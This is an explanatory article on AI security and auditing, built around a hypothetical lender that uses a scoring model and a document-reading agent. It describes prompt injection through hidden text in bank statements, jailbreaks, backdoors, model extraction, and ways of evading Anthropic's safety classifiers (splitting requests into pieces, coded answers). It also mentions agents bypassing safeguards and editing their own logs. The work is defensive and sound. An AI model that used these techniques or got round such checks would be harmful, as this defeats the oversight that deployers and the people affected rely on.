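# Securing deployed AI systems and auditing their decisions

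## The threats to a deployed AI system and the questions an audit asks

An organisation that deploys an AI system has to secure it, which means keeping outsiders and its own staff from misusing, manipulating or stealing it. Any measure that makes any of these acts harder is a safeguard. The organisation also has to account for the system's decisions to the people they affect, to regulators and sometimes to a court. It usually does this through an audit, a structured check of the system against a stated standard by someone entitled to report failure.

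The pairing of security with auditing goes back at least to Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), who imagined in *The ethics of artificial intelligence* a bank that uses a learned algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the algorithm is not given applicants' race, but its approval rate for black applicants keeps dropping. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network. If it is a decision tree, a chain of simple questions that a person can read, an auditor might discover that it relies on addresses in poor districts. They therefore wanted such systems to be "transparent to inspection". They also wanted them to be "robust against manipulation", and gave the example of an airport luggage scanner that a smuggler defeats by packing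 a particular shape beside a pistol. They complained that machine-learning journals seldom covered robustness of this kind. The subject has since been widely studied. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, reports more than 11,000 papers on it between 2021 and July 2024.

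### A lender with two models

A hypothetical lender receives 50,000 loan applications a year through its website and uses two models to process them. The scoring model takes some thirty numbers about an applicant (income, existing debts, years in the current job, missed payments) and estimates the probability of default. The lender accepts applicants whose probability is below a fixed threshold and declines the rest. The other model is a language model, the technology behind chatbots, which the lender rents from its developer. It works as an agent, which means it acts through tools. It opens the payslips and bank statements that applicants upload, copies the figures into the application record, and drafts the letter once the lender has decided.

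A model here is a mathematical function, and its weights are the learned numbers inside it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The lender stores the scoring model's weights on its servers, while the developer keeps the language model's weights. Each time the language model runs, it receives a prompt, one long text that combines the lender's standing instructions (the system prompt), the applicant's documents and the current task. Its tools are the document store, the application record and an email account. The logs record the inputs, the outputs, the tools the agent used and who approved the result.

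The agent's users are loan officers, who log in and give it tasks. Applicants never log in, but their documents end up in the agent's prompt, and many of the threats come from those documents.

The set-up is close to real practice. All major US banks now run agents in areas such as payments and wealth management, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). One of Reuters' unnamed sources said that banks need to record which systems an agent reached, what it did there and whether a person approved it.

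### What attackers want and what they can reach

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by goal. An attacker may want to cause a wrong output, extract confidential information, or make the system too slow or broken to use. Generative models add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting help with something the developer has forbidden, such as writing a phishing email. Attacks are then sorted by what the attacker can reach, which may be the training data, the documents, the weights, or only the user input field. Attackers also differ in knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the system completely, while a black-box attacker sees little more than inputs and outputs. The term "black-box model" has a different meaning. It refers to a model whose route from input to output a person cannot follow by reading it.

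Anyone who supplies an input can try altering it. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong output, often without a person noticing the change. The taxonomy's examples include stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed-limit signs. At the lender, an adversarial example might be a scanned payslip on which a loan officer reads 2,100 euros and the language model reads 3,100.

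A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden. The attacker is the user, who needs no access beyond the ability to prompt the model. For example, a loan officer who coaxes the agent into producing a convincing false bank statement has jailbroken it. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a domain, so defenders worry about it far more than about one that succeeds only once, by luck.

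In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else plants instructions in material the model reads, causing it to act against the user's interests. For example, a loan applicant could put white text on a white page of a bank statement, telling the agent to record a higher income. The loan officer who opens the file would see nothing odd. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use *direct* for instructions from the user. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, analysed a public competition in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once. This doesn't show that every model is hijacked often, but an applicant with a forged statement may need only one success.

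Poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker who controls some of the training data adds or changes examples so that the finished model makes errors the attacker has chosen. The lender retrains its scoring model each year on its own past loans, so a fraudster could plant loans that train the model to treat a rare detail as a sign of good credit, then include that detail in later applications. This variant is called a backdoor, and it is the only attack in the NIST survey of predictive models that requires control over both the training data and the later inputs. The supplier of the rented language model could also deliver it with a backdoor already in its weights. Researchers have built backdoors of this kind that survived further safety training.

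Attackers may also want to steal the model itself. Copying the weights off a server is an ordinary break-in, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computers to conventional security manuals. Model extraction requires no break-in, because the attacker sends the model many queries and fits a copy to the answers. The copy's weights will differ from the original's, but it may decide most cases the same way, and a fraudster can then test applications on it in private until one passes. Queries can also expose past customers. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which at a lender reveals whether that person once borrowed.

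Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names several of these attacks. It covers high-risk systems, including those that score individuals' creditworthiness. Once the high-risk duties apply, such systems must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. A separate paragraph covers unintentional errors and faults. An example would be a scoring model trained in good economic years and then used in a recession. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls resistance to such shifts natural robustness.

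The list does not include prompt injection. A regulator could probably interpret the list to cover it, since injected text is an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The loan officer with the jailbreak fits less well, because the officer is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Banks have protected software for decades, and many of their methods still apply to the servers, passwords and networks around a model, but not to the model itself.

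A language model receives the lender's standing instructions and the applicant's payslip as a single run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be fixed. Programmers send the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs that text as an instruction. A language model can't keep the two separate, because it only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. Developers can train it to give some passages priority, or mark the untrusted ones, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish instructions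 from other text. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can persuade to use powers the outsider lacks.

He argues from how these models work that a full cure may never come, but he hedges the claim and offers no proof. Who is right makes little difference to the lender, though. The NIST taxonomy also suggests that designers assume some injections will succeed. Under both positions, the lender has to plan around the worst an applicant could do with the agent's tools.

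The other difficulty is that nobody wrote the rule the model follows. With a conventional program, an engineer specifies a rule, a tester checks the program against it, and a programmer repairs the faulty line. The lender's scoring model learned its rule from past loans. If it gives too high a score to some odd combination of job title and account age, there is no line to repair. The lender can retrain the model, but that may also change decisions unrelated to the fault.

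Guarantees are scarce for the same reason. Cryptographers can prove some schemes secure under stated conditions, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. Defenders therefore adopt measures because they seem to work, and a new attack can defeat them. Security practice for agents is even newer, and in January CAISI (2026) was asking for ways to measure and improve their security.

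### A threat model in four lines

If no defence stops everything, the lender has to decide what to defend, against whom, and how well. A threat model records these decisions. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large AI developers' own association, describes how those developers use threat models to choose safeguards and then to judge whether they work. The developers are concerned with weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, but a lender can apply the same method on one page, with four lines for each threat.

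| | Manipulated documents | Copied scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The income and debt figures that reach the scoring model | The scoring model's weights, and what they reveal about past borrowers |
| Attacker | An applicant, or a broker who files for many applicants | A fraud ring that wants to rehearse applications |
| Access | Uploads documents, sees the decision letter, can apply again | Submits applications and sees the outcomes; has no login |
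| Acceptable loss | 100,000 euros a year in bad loans; no leak of another applicant's file | No theft of the weights; a rough copy, if it takes thousands of applications to build |

People often leave out the last line, which states how much risk is tolerable. Vassilev and colleagues don't set a general level because, they argue, it depends on the application. But if the line is left blank, nobody can say whether a safeguard is good enough.

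As an invented example, suppose that one applicant in a hundred hides instructions in a document, which makes 500 attempts a year, and that the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, is 2 per cent. The lender then makes ten bad loans a year. At an average loss of 6,000 euros each, they cost 60,000 euros, which is within its limit. But if a broker tries a hundred different versions of the hidden instructions, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, and the broker can reuse the successful version for every client. The attacker's ability to apply again, recorded in the access line, matters more here than the success rate.

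Tightening the limit has drawbacks too. A system optimised for robustness may be less accurate, and Vassilev and colleagues add that its results may also become less fair. A lender that hardens its scoring model therefore has to recheck which applicants it turns down.

### What an audit has to find out

That check belongs to the second task, where four terms are often confused. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, such as when the lender publishes which thirty numbers it uses and which years of loans it trained on. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can read a model and follow it from input to output, which is possible with a one-page table of points but not with a large neural network. An explanation tells the recipient of a decision, in terms they can understand, how it came about. The paragraph in the letter that gives high existing debts as the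 reason for a refusal is an example. An audit can go ahead with little of any of these. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against predefined standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. Documentation, traceable data and access to logs make that evaluation possible. The organisation's own staff may carry out the audit, though Verma and colleagues report that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible.

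An explanation can sound right without describing how the decision was made. In the lender's system, the scoring model makes the decision and the language model writes the letter. Given an applicant's file and the word "declined", the language model can write a sensible paragraph about debt without any information on how the score arose. This paragraph is plausible, in that it convinces the applicant and probably the loan officer, but it is faithful only if it matches what actually produced the output. Suppose the applicant's debts were harmless and the postcode caused the refusal. Someone could test the debt explanation by lowering the debts in a copy of the application, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the scoring model again. If the application is still refused, debt cannot have been the deciding reason.

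A faithful explanation can also help people cheat. An applicant who learns the exact debt level at which the answer would have changed might pay off some debt, or might forge the figure instead. Vassilev and colleagues count less informative outputs among the possible defences against hostile prompting, and they cite research that found trade-offs between explainability and robustness, the two properties that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted together.

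An auditor who arrives at the lender has, in the main, three things to ask.

1. Why did this applicant get this decision?
2. Is the rule behind the decisions lawful?
3. Would the system act the same if nobody were observing it?

A faithful explanation answers the first question but may not answer the second. Every letter can be accurate about its own case while the decisions as a whole disadvantage one group. Addresses can carry much of the same information as race, so the imagined bank cannot rule out bias by saying that its algorithm never saw race. An auditor has to look at the pattern of decisions across thousands of applicants. Verma and colleagues cite an audit by the news organisation ProPublica, which reported that COMPAS, a tool US courts used to predict reoffending, was biased against defendants of colour.

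The third question barely applies to the scoring model. The model gives the same score for the same thirty numbers whether or not it is being audited, so the auditor need only confirm that the version tested is the version in use. The agent is harder to test because its behaviour depends on everything in the prompt, and a test application with tidy invented documents may differ from a real one in ways that change what the agent does. Auditors therefore also need logs from ordinary working days, and those logs are of little use if the agent can edit them. One of Reuters' sources said banks have begun to keep records out of their agents' reach.

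## Training a model to resist manipulated inputs

One way to secure a system is to change the model so that a manipulated input no longer produces the output the attacker wants. Researchers have worked on this longest with images, where they can specify the exact size of an alteration.

A model receives an image as a list of numbers. A photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who shifts every number by at most ε in the direction that raises the total can raise it by up to ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|). No single shift is visible, but the effects of all 3,072 add up. Neural networks are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in the input roughly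 as such a sum would. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which way to shift each number.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts these attacks into the training itself. The developer looks for weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

x is an image, y its correct label, f the model with weights θ, and δ the alteration. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no number in the image changes by more than ε. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training images. The goal is to find the weights that minimize the average loss when every image has the worst alteration allowed.

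Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it. It changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, cuts any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats. Then it updates the weights using the altered image and the correct label. With ten steps per image, training takes roughly ten times as much computation.

For the lender's scoring model, the permitted change would be whatever an applicant can fake. Stated income might vary by 1,000 euros a month, while debts reported by a credit bureau stay fixed. Training against the worst case would make the model rely less on stated income. That would also hurt honest applicants whose income is the strongest part of their application.

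RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures how well such training works. It reports each model's ordinary accuracy on untouched images and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under attack. In the main CIFAR-10 table, an attack may change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels, and the standard test combines four attack methods. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) described the model that was still in first place in April 2026. That model was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images.

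| CIFAR-10 model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| A robust and an ordinary network combined, 2024 | 95.19% | 69.71% |

The best model on CIFAR-10 still gets about one attacked image in four wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top entry on RobustBench reaches 75.22 per cent on ordinary images and only 42.66 per cent under attack. Scores under attack are upper limits, since a better attack can lower them. One CIFAR-10 model would have ranked first with 75.28 per cent on the standard test, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10 per cent.

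More data and larger networks make a model more robust to manipulated inputs, but probably can't make it fully robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research on CIFAR-10 estimating that robustness levels off near 90 per cent, partly because some altered images fool people too.

### What robustness costs

The table understates how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making a model robust. The top model scores only 1.1 points below the ordinarily trained one, but that reference model is a smaller network trained without the synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench tables with better reference models. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model scores 99.5 per cent, 5.8 points above the top robust model. The robust model therefore misclassifies 6.3 per cent of unmodified images, more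 than twelve times the undefended model's 0.5 per cent.

Part of this gap comes from comparing different architectures. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a related design, the average loss on CIFAR-10 fell from 12.0 points to 7.6. On ImageNet, a harder dataset with a thousand classes, every model had an exact match. The average loss there was 8.5 points, which is probably the fairest single estimate of the loss from this kind of training.

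Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Let a be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, g the accuracy gained on those, and c the accuracy lost on the rest. If all errors are equally bad, the training is worthwhile when a × g is greater than (1 − a) × c. With the top model's gain of 73.7 points and a loss of 1.1, attacks have to make up at least 1.5 per cent of inputs. With a loss of 5.8 points, the threshold is over 7 per cent, assuming that the better undefended model also fails completely under attack. The lender expected manipulation in 1 per cent of applications, so on these numbers the training would create more errors than it prevents. The lender might still go ahead because a fraudulent loan costs it far more than turning away a good customer, though that customer may disagree with the choice.

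### A guarantee from random noise

A model that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against an untried one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a method for proving a limit below which no change to an input can alter the prediction. The method wraps an existing classifier, the base model, in the following procedure.

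1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here.
2. Let the base model classify each copy, and count the votes for each class.
3. Return the class with the most votes, or no answer if the lead is too thin.
4. From the counts, calculate pA, a share of votes that the winning class almost certainly reaches, and pB, a share that no other class exceeds.
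5. Calculate the certified radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.90 and pB = 0.10, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works because an alteration moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is short compared with the width of the cloud, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and the votes can't change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the votes change most when the base model has a flat border between the classes, at right angles to the move. In that case, the winner's share after a move of length d is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), which in the example stays above one half until d reaches 0.64.

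The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. No alteration of length 0.64 or less can change the smoothed model's answer. Within that limit, an attacker could move one value by 163 of 255 levels, a hundred values by 16 each, or a thousand by 5 each.

The number does not mean that the answer is right. If the model misreads a payslip to begin with, the certificate covers the misreading. It also leaves out changes that are large in this measure but trivial to a person, such as turning the scan by one degree. Beyond 0.64 the answer may hold or not. An attacker inside the radius can also push the vote close to even, so that the procedure often gives no answer. And there is a small chance that the certificate is false, because the votes are a sample. (Cohen and colleagues kept it to 0.1 per cent.)

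This training also does not help against ordinary forgery. If an applicant edits a payslip so that it plainly shows 3,100 euros, even a perfectly robust model will read 3,100, as a loan officer would.

The method was also slow and inaccurate at first. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies and, on ImageNet, took 110 seconds. At a radius of 0.5, the smoothed model was both correct and certified on 49 per cent of images, and its ordinary accuracy was 67 per cent. At a radius of 3.0, those figures fell to 12 and 44 per cent. Developers have since added a denoiser, a second network that removes the noise before the base model classifies the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that errors in the denoiser's estimate of the amount of noise degrade the result. Training the base model to tolerate these errors raised certified accuracy on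 three image benchmarks, including ImageNet.

### Refusals, known attacks and ranked instructions

A developer can't write an ε into the formula for a language model, so the training relies on examples. In refusal training, people or other models write forbidden requests and pair each with a refusal, and the developer adjusts the weights until the refusal becomes the more likely response. The examples must also include harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. Otherwise the model learns to refuse too much, and the lender's agent won't explain to a loan officer how to recognise a forged bank statement.

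Developers can train a model on jailbreaks that testers or search programs have already found, each paired with the answer the model should have given. This is adversarial training with the inner maximum taken over only the listed attacks. The worst loss on the list cannot exceed the worst loss over everything an attacker might write, so a good result on the list sets no limit on what a new attack can do. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that stronger attacks had broken many image defences that lacked proofs of robustness, and attackers who adapt to a language model's training have broken trained defences too.

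Hidden text in a bank statement requires different training, because the instructions in it may be for permitted tasks. Entering an income of 3,100 euros is an ordinary task, but here the instruction comes from the applicant's document. Instruction-hierarchy training therefore teaches the model to rank instructions by their source. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user, then any text that the model retrieves from documents, web pages or tools. Markers in the prompt show where each part begins. The developer writes examples in which a lower-ranked part contradicts a higher one, and trains the model to respond as if the lower instruction were absent. In other examples there is no conflict, and the model should follow the lower-ranked instruction. If the loan officer asks for the letter in Spanish and the system prompt doesn't mention language, the model should write it in Spanish.

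The difficult cases are documents that have a legitimate reason to include text that sounds like an order. A real bank may print "disregard the previous statement, which contained an error", and the agent should treat that as a fact about the figures. It learns to distinguish information from commands through examples. The ranking is a tendency in the weights, so it makes the agent less likely to obey a document but can't rule it out. In CAISI's hijacking competition, at least one attack succeeded against every model, whatever training the models had received.

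Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, that further training of this kind is among the most common defences. It adds almost no computation to each answer, but each model must be trained separately, which takes computing power, expertise and data. The training also requires the model's weights. The lender doesn't have these for its language model, so it can only choose a model whose developer has done this training well.

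Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six openly available models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, with six different defences. In 13,800 recorded trials, within one type of attack, the choice of model made more difference than the choice of defence, but this did not hold across types. The prompts were already public and nobody had tuned them to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

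### Why a paraphrase is not a small change

The image proofs depend on a distance that roughly reflects meaning. If every pixel changes by a few levels, the picture still shows the same thing. Text has no such measure. "The loan was approved" and "The loan was not approved" differ by one word and mean opposite things, while "The bank agreed to lend her the money" shares almost no words with the first sentence and means much the same. A guarantee that a model's output stays the same when up to five words change would therefore cover the sentence with the opposite meaning but not the paraphrase. Developers could use a model that turns sentences into numbers and measure the distance between those numbers, but that model is also a neural network, and an attacker can look for sentences whose distances it gets wrong.

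Several defences apply smoothing to text anyway, by assuming that the attack occupies a short, fragile stretch of it. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the responses. Its guarantee holds if changing some small number of characters disables the attack. Erase-and-Check deletes words from the end of the prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on what remains. Its guarantee holds if the attack is at the end of the prompt and is no longer than the most text the method deletes. Both assumptions fit an older family of attacks, in which a program adds near-gibberish to the end of a forbidden request. SmoothLLM cut the success rate of these attacks to below 1 per cent when it changed a tenth of the characters.

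Many jailbreaks are now fluent prose, such as a role-play or an invented scenario, and the attack is in the text's meaning. Pratap and colleagues tested both methods on prompts of this kind. Deleting more words didn't change the attack success rate, because the attack wasn't in the ending of any prompt. Random character changes raised the rate in one of their case studies. The theorems are still correct, but these prompts don't meet their conditions, so the lender has only the protection that the model's own training gives.

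### The Defense Trilemma

SmoothLLM is one example of a wrapper, a program that processes a prompt before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, asked whether any wrapper that rewrites prompts could be perfect. They give each prompt x a score f(x) for how far the model's behaviour departs from what is acceptable, and count x as safe if the score is below a threshold τ. The wrapper turns x into D(x). Ideally it would have these properties:

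- **Continuity.** Similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation.** Safe prompts pass through unchanged, so D(x) = x.
- **Completeness.** Every rewritten prompt is safe, so f(D(x)) < τ.

They prove that no wrapper can have all of them, provided that the score varies continuously, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the prompts form a connected space, one without gaps. (A technical condition also requires that any two different prompts can be told apart.)

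A one-dimensional example shows the whole argument. Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let the score of x be x, and let the threshold be 0.5. The wrapper leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged because those prompts are safe. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt's score is not below the threshold. The result still holds if the wrapper may reword safe prompts, as long as their scores stay the same.

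Bhatt and colleagues had a proof-checking program verify the mathematics, so the doubts concern the assumptions and how much follows from them. The theorem only produces a prompt exactly at the threshold, which does no damage if the lender sets τ where behaviour is still harmless. To show that some prompts stay clearly unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that the score rises more steeply near the threshold than the wrapper can push it down. They built a smooth wrapper for an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sorted its prompts into 82 groups by style. The theory predicted that 3 groups would remain unsafe, and all 3 did, but so did 65 others about which it made no prediction. This is thin support for the theory as a guide to real systems.

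Continuity is the easiest assumption to give up. A wrapper that replaces every unsafe prompt with one fixed harmless text is complete and leaves safe prompts alone, but it is discontinuous at the threshold. In the same experiment, a wrapper free to make large enough jumps left no group above the threshold. Ordinary filters are also discontinuous because they either block a request or let it through. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover these filters, nor does it cover filters on the model's output, human review, or better training of the model. The practical obstacle for a blocking filter is recognising which prompts are unsafe.

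Real prompts also consist of separate symbols, with gaps between them. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always draw a continuous surface through the observed scores, which is true, but the troublesome point on that surface may not match any text that someone could type. Their other reply doesn't need continuity. On a finite set of prompts, a wrapper that is complete and leaves safe prompts alone must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Such a wrapper is meant to do this, since it works by merging attacks with harmless prompts, but it makes record-keeping harder. Once the wrapper has run, the model receives the same text whether or not there was an attack, so a lender that cleans its applicants' documents has to log the originals first.

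## Screening requests and answers for misuse

AI developers use classifiers to detect unsafe requests and answers. These are smaller models that read each request together with the main model's answer and score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in detail. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built the system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

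### From a written policy to a classifier

The developer first writes a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Because real requests for weapons are rare, language models generate synthetic examples from the rules, and the developer trains the classifier on them. When the policy changes, the developer edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier.

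The lender could do the same for document fraud. Its policy might allow the agent to explain how to recognise a forged bank statement but forbid it to produce a realistic one. The lender can't assume the model's developer has covered this. Anthropic says, for example, that its classifiers for cyberattacks don't cover fraud and scams, though separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics.

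Anthropic's first generation of classifiers, from 2025, screened requests with one classifier and answers with another. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but required 23.7 per cent more computing and made the model refuse another 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. Anthropic also paid outsiders for successful attacks through a bounty programme, and the participants found one universal jailbreak.

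### Judging the answer together with the request

Later attackers exploited the separation between the two classifiers. Some split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, scattered them through a long text, and had the model put them together. Others had the model answer in code, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request.

Suppose a loan officer tells the lender's agent to call a bank statement a "recipe" and a salary payment "flour". The agent then writes, "Add 3,100 grams of flour on the 28th." This sentence looks harmless on its own, but a classifier that also reads the request can detect that the recipe is a forged bank statement.

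Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Each of these later scores is based on the request and everything written so far. If a score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer partway. This design also helps against scattered requests, because the pieces often become recognisable once the model starts to assemble them.

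Disguises of this kind make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. The gap between the two is concerning because an attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

### A cheap check on all traffic

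The exchange classifier was more robust, but it cost 50 per cent more to run than the pair it replaced. Almost all traffic is harmless, so most of that money was spent checking things like homework and emails. A cascade avoids this by running a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one only on what the first check flags. Many false positives are acceptable in the first check because a flag triggers the second check rather than a refusal.

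In the production system, the cheap check is a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. The main model has to compute these anyway. For each token t, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

The result is a log-odds score, where zero means harm is as likely as not and higher scores mean it is more likely. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations.

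Single tokens can score high by accident, so the system uses a moving average:

mₜ = (1 − β) mₜ₋₁ + β zₜ

Suppose β is 0.1 and a harmless text has an average score of −4. One token with a score of 6 raises the average only to −3, and it takes five such tokens in a row to raise it above zero. A short stretch of harmful text can therefore appear before the system reacts, and the user keeps any text already displayed.

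Training the probe is harder than running it because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open with three harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag them. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over windows of 16 tokens and gave the most weight to the places the probe scored highest for harm, so the harmless opening has little effect on training. A high score in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily, as it should be, since one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

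When the probe's score passes its threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, which corresponds to a 77 per cent probability of harm. If the classifier instead gives −4, which more strongly indicates harmless text, the result is −0.15 and the probability falls to about 46 per cent.

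Combining the classifier with the probe works better than using either alone because they make different mistakes. The classifier scores the text, while the probe uses the main model's processing of it. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of two text classifiers did. An attacker has to get past both with the same prompt. For this purpose, the probe only has to predict harm, not explain why the main model answered as it did. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

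### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems by red-teaming, in which people attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $35,000. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions and drew out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

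| System | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system: probe, then both | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

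The cost savings are the best-supported result. The production system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier and adds roughly 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Its refusal rate was measured on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of that traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. That is far below the original 2025 system's 0.38 per cent, but two other systems in the table refused less.

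The evidence on robustness is weaker than 1,736 hours of red-teaming would suggest, because the comparison depends on a handful of successful attacks. If the production system were no more robust than the last generation, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. Under the usual assumption that discoveries are independent, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12 per cent. The campaigns also differed in their rewards, some of their questions and the model being protected.

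No participant found a universal jailbreak that got the production system to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found one against the cascade of text classifiers either, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme measures what its participants can do in the time they are willing to spend, and a well-funded attacker may have more skill and time.

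Ordinary software faults can defeat all of these safeguards. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks. The lender should therefore test what happens when its screening program crashes or times out. If the exchange goes through unscreened, an attacker can bypass screening by making the program fail.

### False alarms when harm is rare

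Screening with a false-positive rate of only 0.05 per cent can still flag far more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them are harmful, and the screening catches 95 per cent of those. Each day it would flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones.

- True flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False flags: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged exchanges are harmful, so a flag on its own is weak evidence against the person who triggered it. The screening still reduced 10 million exchanges to about 5,100 and missed only five harmful ones.

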